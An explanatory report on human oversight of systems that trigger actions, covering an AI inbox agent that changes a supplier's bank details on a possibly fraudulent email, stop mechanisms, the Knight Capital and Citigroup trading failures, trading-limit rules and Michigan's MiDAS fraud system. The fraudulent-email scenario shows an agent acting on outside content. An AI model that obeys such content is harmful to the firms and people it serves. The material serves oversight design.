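# Human oversight of AI systems that trigger actions in other systems

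## How triggered actions work and where people can oversee them

A triggered action is something an automated system does in another system in response to an event, such as a message arriving, a price moving or a date passing. The software might send a message, make a payment, delete data or impose a penalty, often before anyone has checked. Human oversight means that people can check, stop or undo these actions. Ordinary software has triggered actions like these for decades, as when stock systems reorder goods that are running low or banks collect payments on set dates. More recently, companies have begun to hand such work to AI agents, which are AI models that choose and carry out steps with software tools to reach a goal.

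*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. In six of them, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, a new email or a database change can start an agent that finishes its task without human involvement. The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so the count of six reflects what developers describe.

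### An email, a record and a payment

Suppose a furniture maker owes a timber supplier €18,400. A manager approved the invoice last week, but the bank returned the payment because the supplier's account had closed. The payment software is holding the money until the supplier's record shows a new account. On Monday, an email with new bank details arrives in the supplier's name and triggers an AI agent that handles the accounts inbox. The agent reads the email, finds the supplier in the accounting system and replaces the old account number. This change causes the payment software to release the money. The whole process takes less than a minute, and no one learns of it until a clerk reads the bank statement on Tuesday.

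An event is a change that someone has set a system to detect, such as a message arriving, a record changing or a date passing. A trigger is the link that starts an action when an event occurs. A triggered action is an action that one system carries out in another because an event occurred, without a person starting that particular action. Here the email is an event, the inbox setting that starts the agent is a trigger, and the agent's edit to the supplier's record is a triggered action. That edit is also an event for the payment software, where a second trigger starts the payment. Triggered actions form a chain when the result of one is the event that triggers the next.

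The manager agreed to pay the supplier, but nobody agreed to pay this account. If a fraudster wrote the email, the money has gone to the fraudster even though both systems worked as their owners configured them. Perhaps the finance department set up the payment trigger years ago, when only clerks could edit supplier records and so acted as an undocumented safeguard. The IT department may then have added the agent this spring.

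The payment software follows a fixed rule. If a supplier's record gains a valid account number and a payment is waiting, the software sends the payment. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the software will do. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The post describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs to check in with a person. Given the same email, the agent might edit the record, write back to ask for confirmation or flag the message as suspicious. A reviewer cannot list the agent's actions in advance and can only limit them through its tools and permissions.

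The fixed rule is predictable but not necessarily safe, because it does not check whether the email looked odd. Many business systems combine the two. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical finance agent that extracts data from invoices, checks it against purchase orders, routes the invoices for approval and triggers payment.

### Degrees of delegation

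Delegation means giving a system authority to decide or act, with or without stated limits. It comes in degrees, which are easiest to tell apart when the responsible person does nothing.

| Degree of delegation | The change of bank details | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| The system suggests | The agent points out the new details and a clerk edits the record | The record stays as it was |
| The system acts after approval | The agent prepares the edit and makes it once a clerk agrees | The record stays as it was |
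| The system acts unless vetoed | The agent announces the edit and makes it after four hours unless a clerk objects | The record changes and the payment leaves |
| The system acts alone | The agent edits the record at once | The payment has already left |

An action that needs approval waits until someone approves it, while an action subject to veto goes ahead unless someone stops it. If the clerk who reviews supplier payments is off sick, an approval requirement delays the supplier's money, whereas a veto arrangement lets a fraudulent payment through.

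The idea of grading automation is older than AI agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They also observed that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. For example, a clerk who once typed in account numbers now has to spot bad edits among hundreds of good ones.

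*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and works with the agent. At level 3 the agent takes the lead and consults the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot proceed, needs a password or wants agreement to a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action.

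The scheme fits triggered actions imperfectly. It defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, but in the furniture maker's case an outsider's email started the work. Nobody inside the company fills any of the five roles unless the company assigns someone to it.

Each kind of action needs its own level of delegation, because one system can perform actions with very different consequences. The furniture maker loses little if the agent sorts the inbox alone, but a person should approve a change to a supplier's bank details. A change to a supplier's phone number needs more care than it seems to, because the clerk may call that number to confirm the next change of bank details. A single label for the whole system would hide these differences. For example, the furniture maker could truthfully say that a human approves every payment, even if the agent alone decides which account receives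 the money.

Some products already draw such distinctions. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. They also found that HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default but can run in the background without it when triggered by an event. Nannini and colleagues would go further and choose the oversight for each action as it comes up, using live information such as the model's confidence and who could be affected. Under that approach, a €40 refund and an €18,400 transfer could need different oversight even though both are payments.

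### Before, during and after the action

People can oversee a triggered action before, during or after it happens. The system may wait for a person's approval before it acts. A person may instead watch while the system acts and be able to step in. People may also check some or all of the actions afterward.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This definition covers rule-based software as well as AI. EU law adds further requirements. Drawing on research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the relevant information, real authority to override the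 system, and intentions that fit the role. It also asks organisations to allow enough time for oversight.

Formal authority to review or override a system's decisions can have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare data to demand repayments. Staff could review the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without proper review.

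A person can approve an action beforehand only if the chain of systems pauses for the decision. In the furniture maker's case, the clerk also needs the original email, the old account number and a phone number from a source other than the email. The clerk also needs to know that the edit will release €18,400, which may be missing from the agent's request. The clerk must be free to refuse while the supplier presses for money. Even then, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias.

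A person can supervise an action in progress only if it lasts longer than they take to react. A single bank transfer is too quick, but a supervisor can intervene while an agent works through 4,000 supplier records in an afternoon, provided that they can see the edits as they happen and have a stop mechanism, meaning a manual or automatic way to halt the system's actions quickly. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others had no documented stop option despite running autonomously, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A stop mechanism must also halt every system in the chain. If the supervisor halts only the agent, the payment software keeps releasing money for records that the agent has already changed.

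Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that shutdowns that depend on set conditions have another weakness, because someone has to foresee those conditions and agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. They add that rolling a system back requires a safe state to return to, which some actions destroy.

Review after action therefore suits reversible actions, whose effects people can undo in time and at acceptable cost. The clerk can restore the old account number in a minute, but the company may never recover the money it transferred. Restoring the number also needs care, because changing the record again may trigger another payment. For irreversible actions, a later review can still find a faulty rule before it causes many more payments. The reviewer needs logs that connect each payment to the email that led to it, and the authority to change the rule.

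Limits in the software can give a person time to check an action. A hard limit is one that the person or agent doing the work cannot override, such as a ban on paying any account added to the records less than three days ago. A soft limit is a warning that the person doing the work can dismiss. With the three-day ban, the money would still have been in the bank when the clerk found the new account on Tuesday. Not every action justifies such a delay. A later checklist, EDPS (2026), calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements for lower risks.

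### How risk changes over a system's life

A system's lifecycle runs from design and testing through deployment and modification to retirement. Responsibility is usually shared between two organisations, the provider that supplies the AI system and the deployer that uses it under its own authority. A software company might provide the inbox agent that the furniture maker deploys. Staufer and colleagues note that neither fully sees the other's contribution, since the provider cannot anticipate every use and the deployer cannot inspect the underlying model.

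An agent's design determines what it can access, and each unnecessary permission adds an action that could cause harm. Nannini and colleagues cite a draft European cybersecurity standard that gives the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

Testing exposes faults, but it can create false confidence when the test setting is easier than the real one. Anthropic twice had its Claude model run a small vending business. The second attempt, with improved models and tools, went much better in the company's offices, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters.

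The person who sets up a system is often no longer involved once it is deployed. Staufer and colleagues found that users of business platforms configure the triggers and actions by hand, with the AI assisting at level 1 or 2 on the five-level scale. Once deployed, the agents often run at levels 3 to 5.

Changing an agent's tools or working environment can raise the risk even when the model stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent got a new tool, such as one that can edit a database, or a new working environment.

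When a system is retired, the danger is that its connections to other systems stay active. If the furniture maker moves to new accounting software but leaves the old payment trigger running with valid bank credentials, a stray edit in the old system can still send money, and by then nobody may be responsible for watching it.

### Errors in long chains

The furniture maker's chain has two triggered actions, but the agent's part alone involves several steps, and larger workflows have many more. Suppose that a chain has 20 steps, that each is right 99% of the time, and that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole chain is right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

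0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 in every 100 chains therefore contain at least one error, so a company that runs 1,000 chains a month can expect around 180 flawed ones. For the whole chain to be right 99% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time, which allows one error in roughly 2,000 attempts.

Real errors are rarely independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long sequences of dependent software operations, compared predictions that assume independence with actual results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed individual segments 94.9% of the time on average, which implies about 35% success over 20 segments, but it achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from the grading, which covers only the final result and the earlier checks that later work depends on, so some errors go uncounted. The other likely cause is that a model that copes with the early part of a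 task tends to cope with the rest.

If errors cluster, the share of wholly correct runs can be much higher than 82%. When each of 20 steps is right in 99% of runs, that share can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors occur in the same run, to 99%, if all the steps fail in the same runs. The 82% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore near the low end of this range. When errors cluster, fewer runs fail, but those that do contain more errors.

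Coding agents can have trouble recovering from failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from SWE-agent, a coding agent that used OpenAI's older GPT-4 model. Its edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may not have caused the later ones, because a hard task makes both more likely. In other cases, an early mistake clearly causes later ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps reuse an early mistake as if it were correct, so the output looks consistent but is wrong. For example, if a supplier's record contains a false account number, every later check that compares a payment with the record will pass.

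The simple calculation also leaves out error correction. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step becomes 99.9% reliable and the 20-step chain is right about 98% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this approach much further by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. In the model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, survival over a long run depends mainly on how quickly the system detects errors and recovers from them. For the furniture maker, recovery has to happen between the email and the transfer, which are less than a minute apart unless someone has built in a delay.

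## Automated trading: Knight Capital, Citigroup and the rules on limits

Some failures of automated trading software are unusually well documented because regulators can demand the internal records and publish what they find. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London mistyped an order, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. Both firms used programs that followed fixed rules, not AI, and both had staff watching them.

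### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The main record of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault lay in SMARS, Knight's program for sending orders to stock exchanges. When a customer's order (the "parent" order) arrived, it triggered SMARS to create smaller "child" orders and send them wherever shares were available. Knight had delegated this work completely, and nobody approved the child orders individually.

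SMARS contained an old feature called Power Peg, which also sent child orders. A counting function added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change, but the fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the feature.

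In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new code instead. From 27 July it installed the update in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still held the old code.

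The exchange's programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

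In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have without Knight's trades, and some got better ones.

The danger built up through changes that each looked minor. The 2005 change broke code that nobody was using, and the 2012 change made that code active again. The new code worked, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem, and someone would have had to check what was on each server to find it.

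### Why nobody at Knight stopped it in time

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Orders that customers wanted filled before the market opened at 9:30 had triggered the emails. These orders were separate from the ones that led to the losses, but the same faulty installation caused both problems. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The wording may not have helped, since a message that an obsolete feature is disabled sounds harmless. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had routinely monitored these messages.

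Once the market opened, senior staff saw that something was wrong. Knight's main risk screen, PMON, showed a large position building up in an account used partly for trades the firm's software could not match to a customer's order. PMON did not display the account's $2 million limit, so viewers had to know it already. It gave no automatic alerts, and its figures lagged and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

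Even a perfect screen could not have stopped the orders, because Knight had not connected PMON or the account's $2 million limit to the software that sent them. The limit did not even produce a warning, as a soft limit would. Knight's unwanted positions grew to more than $6.6 billion. The firm did have a stronger control for certain strategies of one trading group, where its software automatically shut down trading when results breached a limit.

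Knight also had checks for erroneous orders, but most of them examined customers' orders before SMARS received them, and there was nothing wrong with those orders. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. SMARS had a price cap, but it did not apply to these 212 orders, which were for the opening auction and had reached Knight before the market opened.

Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, so its technicians searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too and new orders now activated it there. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, a rollback needs a safe state to return to, but the old version of SMARS was safe only as long as no order carried the flag.

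Staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS from the market, then looked for the fault afterwards. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, which is a hard decision for a technician to make without instructions. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had also missed chances to find the weakness earlier. In 2011 its compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

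### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's London trading company, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks.

On the morning of a public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. One of the tools for preparing such a sale was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into PTE, the desk's order system. PTE accepted either a sum of money or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

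The trader checked the value before continuing. The field they looked at normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and PTE had used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard limits, which the regulators call hard blocks, and the rest from soft limits. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose the override without reading the full list. One soft limit applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, so it covered this kind of mistake. Its warning was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing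 price data it showed only that the basket's value could not be found.

A final confirmation window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The trader clicked "OK", and the regulators do not explain why. An incident on the same desk in November 2020 suggests that traders had grown used to dismissing warnings. A trader had closed a pop-up that turned out to matter, and said that traders often got it because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored how traders overrode soft limits in PTE. People who oversee AI agents can likewise get used to clicking through approval prompts.

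The two notices appear to disagree about how much Citigroup's controls blocked. The PRA reports that $196 billion of orders reached CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system, which implies that $248 billion did not. The FCA reports that controls stopped $255 billion and that $189 billion went forward. The figures describe different points in the same process:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
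| Basket entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The difference is the $7 billion in seven orders that CitiSmart did not accept, because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The last three rows leave $1.4 billion unaccounted for, which equals the amount sold, so the final figure probably excludes completed sales.

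Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what reached the algorithm, largely because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day. The trader cancelled the basket after the algorithm had been running for less than 14 minutes. In the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Alerts that reached the wrong people

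Citigroup had a desk that monitored orders like these, but its staff were on leave that morning and one post had been vacant for a year. At 08:48, minutes before the mistake, the desk handed its duties to a team that mainly served outside clients. Within six seconds of the orders reaching CitiSmart, 284 alerts appeared on the monitoring screen, each for an order worth more than $25 million. The covering team did not escalate them. As prices fell, the team telephoned other desks and read news services to find out why, although its own monitoring system showed the cause.

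A separate team monitored for disorderly markets. CitiSmart sent 234 alerts about suspended orders to the team's software, which filtered out 226 of them. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed a problem while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They opened a risk system at 09:07, expecting the desk to have a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but it was negative by $800 million and changing quickly. The trader returned to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

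The FCA calls a hard limit on the total value of a basket the main control against this kind of error. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk had no basket limit. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket, so PTE stopped the 58 orders and let the others through. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the limit on individual orders to $250 million.

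A $4 billion limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is about 69 times the sale the trader intended. It would not have stopped a mistaken basket of $3 billion. Banks sometimes have good reason to place very large orders, so a hard limit has to leave room for them. To catch mistakes below that limit, the bank depends on other limits and on people who take warnings seriously.

Limits can also become outdated. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. A limit also does not work as a hard limit if traders can raise it themselves. In another part of the business, traders changed the maximum value in a price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February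 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not test how an order moved through all of them. Testing this way can miss failures in the whole process when each system works as designed. The algorithm did what Citigroup expected when it began executing the 284 sell orders it received. Sending a very large test basket from PTE through to a simulated exchange could have shown that no control would stop all of it.

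An earlier incident shows another fault that separate tests can miss. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in its order router, the software that sends child orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart already performed the same check. A bug also switched off three other controls, including one against duplicate orders. That May the router generated about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and more than a million in total before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before Citigroup, whose monitors received no warning because their alerts came from a control that the bug had disabled.

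The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

### What the American and European rules require

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. The rule, codified at *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that have a clearly wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates. It must have direct and exclusive control over the financial limits, so that a customer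 cannot loosen them.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Correct wording would have changed little, because the reviews behind the certificate had never examined the risk of a fault in SMARS.

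The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule when it announced Knight's $12 million penalty. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said that firms should ask what would happen if each component failed, and what would limit the harm. Answering those questions is more demanding than confirming that every control on a list exists.

European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out what MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires of firms that use trading algorithms. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

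RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm away from its live systems, set limits on its trading in advance and have a designated person authorise its use. Someone appointed by senior management must review any material change to the live systems beforehand. The firm must record what the change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it, and must tell the traders responsible and the risk and compliance teams. These rules address several of Knight's failures, although a record of approval does not prove that a technician updated every server.

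Once the algorithm is running, the firm must limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages it sends to exchanges, and the number of times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches its repeat limit, the software must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so a limit of 10,000 trades would have halted Power Peg in about seven seconds.

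A firm may send an order that its limits have blocked, but only as a temporary exception for a particular trade. Its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot lift the limit alone.

The regulation requires both the trader and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens, with alerts appearing within five seconds of the event. Citigroup's 284 alerts appeared about that fast. The regulation also requires staff to respond in good time, which is harder to guarantee than fast alerts.

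RTS 6 requires the firm to have "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Cancelling orders is comparatively easy on exchanges because they have a standard way to do it, which many systems that AI agents act on lack. The kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so it could not have undone Citigroup's sale of $1.4 billion of shares.

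Each year the firm must assess itself against the rules and test whether its systems can cope with twice their highest trading volume of the previous six months. The FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and found that they differed significantly in how well they met RTS 6, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

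### The 2026 guidance on limits and AI

In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance on how to apply these rules, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing grew out of a review that followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA does not name Citigroup, but the bank's mistaken orders in May 2022 reached exchanges in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

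According to ESMA, traders must not be able to override a hard limit, change its settings or get around it by splitting an order into smaller ones. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance teams. ESMA strongly recommends soft limits but does not require them. They should warn both the trader and the monitoring staff before an order leaves the firm. ESMA also recommends that traders have to do something deliberate to override a soft limit, such as entering the order's details again. At Citigroup, the trader overrode hundreds of soft warnings with one click. Retyping the amount would have given the trader another chance to notice which field it was in, though a person in a hurry can repeat a mistake.

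The guidance also covers the kind of loop that caused Knight's losses. Firms should check the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders, so that an algorithm cannot trade more than the parent order allows. The running total matters because child orders can each be small but add up to an enormous amount. SMARS lacked a similar comparison between incoming and outgoing orders.

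The rules on algorithmic trading apply if an algorithm sets an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a person approves the order. ESMA notes that, despite this, some firms may claim that they do not use algorithmic trading because a trader authorises each order. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. In AI terms, the deployer must be able to stop the system without relying on the provider.

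Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. ESMA describes firms that use AI models to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human involvement. It asks firms to consider the risks of these signals when they design their limits. A hard limit works regardless of how a signal arose, because software can block a $5 billion order on its size alone. Choosing the right limit is harder, because a firm may be unable to predict the full range of a model's signals.

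ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider new tests when they retrain an AI component, change a limit or replace a data feed. Knight's history shows that this risk exists without AI, but frequently retraining a model creates many more occasions for it.

Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It does not say how detailed the explanation must be. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's note on the guidance, adds that regulators expect firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessments. The EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, so its strictest requirements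 for permitted systems do not apply to them. The EU reviews the list of high-risk uses each year.

### Where numerical limits work and where they do not

Numerical limits suit trading because software can check the size and price of an order before sending it. The main harm from a bad order is usually financial, and a firm can decide in advance how much it is willing to lose. All orders also pass through a small number of connections to exchanges, where the firm can enforce the limits. If a limit blocks a good order, the firm may miss a favourable price, but it can usually review the order and send it again.

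Some of these controls would also work outside trading. For example, a shop could give an AI agent 212 approved refund requests and have separate software block a 213th refund. The software would not need to judge whether each refund was justified.

But a limit on size cannot detect an error of ordinary size. If Citigroup's trader had sold $58 million of the wrong shares, no limit on value would have helped. The furniture maker's payment has the same problem, because a limit low enough to stop a transfer of €18,400 to a fraudster would also stop the genuine payment.

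Many harmful actions have no meaningful size. An AI agent can delete a customer database with a command as short as the one that deletes a temporary file, and it can reveal a secret in a single email. A limit of 100 emails an hour would contain a runaway loop but would not stop that email. Drug doses can be measured, and software can enforce a maximum, but a dose that is safe for one patient may be dangerous for another who takes different drugs.

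Blocking an action can also cause harm. A blocked trade may cost a bank some money, but a blocked benefit payment can leave someone unable to pay the rent. In such cases, a system that stops whenever it exceeds a limit causes a different harm unless a person is available to decide quickly.

Trading firms also have a strong reason to notice their own mistakes. Knight's loss was about 38 times its fine, and the loss appeared in its accounts almost immediately. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money that people did not owe. Those people bore the cost, and the government could record their payments as income, so a limit based on the operator's own losses would not have stopped the scheme.

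## Michigan's automated fraud findings against unemployed people

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide which benefit claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS compared records, sent questionnaires, recorded findings of fraud and set penalties, often without any employee looking at the case. It then collected the money from tax refunds and wages. The state later reversed about 70% of the findings it reviewed, but as with Robodebt, the people accused bore the cost of the errors.

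Michigan was short of money when it commissioned MiDAS. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3% around the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired FAST Enterprises, a software company, to build the system and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, to advise on fraud detection and manage the project, but it kept control of the decision rules.

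### From a mismatch to a garnished wage

Much of what is known about MiDAS comes from a lawsuit by five former claimants, especially a 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The judge called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", or branching sets of if-then rules. A dissenting judge in a 2023 appeal, which FindLaw published as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, described the forms in more detail. The parties settled before trial, so no jury tested this evidence.

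MiDAS could carry a case through the following chain:

| Event | Triggered action |
|---|---|
| Wage and benefit records do not match, or an employer objects to a claim | MiDAS sends the claimant a questionnaire |
| The claimant does not reply in time, or gives certain answers | MiDAS records a finding of fraud |
| MiDAS or an employee records a finding of fraud | MiDAS sends notices demanding repayment and a penalty |
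| The claimant does not appeal within 30 days | MiDAS sends a demand that includes interest |
| The claimant does not pay | MiDAS requests the claimant's federal and state tax refunds |
| The refunds do not cover the debt | The agency garnishes the claimant's wages, taking part of each pay packet |

The first step produced many false alarms because MiDAS spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. The dissenting judge gave the example of someone who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would treat that person as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when they had no work.

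The questionnaire did not mention fraud or explain what had raised the agency's suspicions. It first asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but answering "No" had no effect on the outcome. It then asked why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, none of which let people say that they had in fact been entitled to the money unless they chose "Other". "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud, as did either of two answers saying that someone else had filed or reported for the claimant. Four answers that suggested a misunderstanding led to a demand for repayment without a fraud penalty. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

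People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used mail had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally deceived the agency, although it had no means of assessing intent. According to the dissent, an investigation by the US Department of Labor found that most of the automated fraud findings resulted from a failure to reply.

The penalty was two or four times the overpayment, depending on the overpayment's size, and both accrued interest of 1% a month. In the dissenting judge's example, someone who had been overpaid $400 would owe $3,232 after four years: the original $400, a penalty of $1,600 and interest of $1,232.

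Under the degrees of delegation described earlier, MiDAS acted unless someone vetoed its decision. The only person consulted was the one accused of fraud, and a veto is a weak safeguard if that person does not know a decision is pending.

### Silence treated as an answer

Many people had ordinary reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched six years of records, so its questions went to people who had long since found work, moved house or stopped checking their benefit accounts. Letters were sent to the addresses already on file, and the post office returned thousands as undeliverable. The agency did not follow them up. Online users received a general email telling them to check their accounts, which did not indicate that it concerned fraud.

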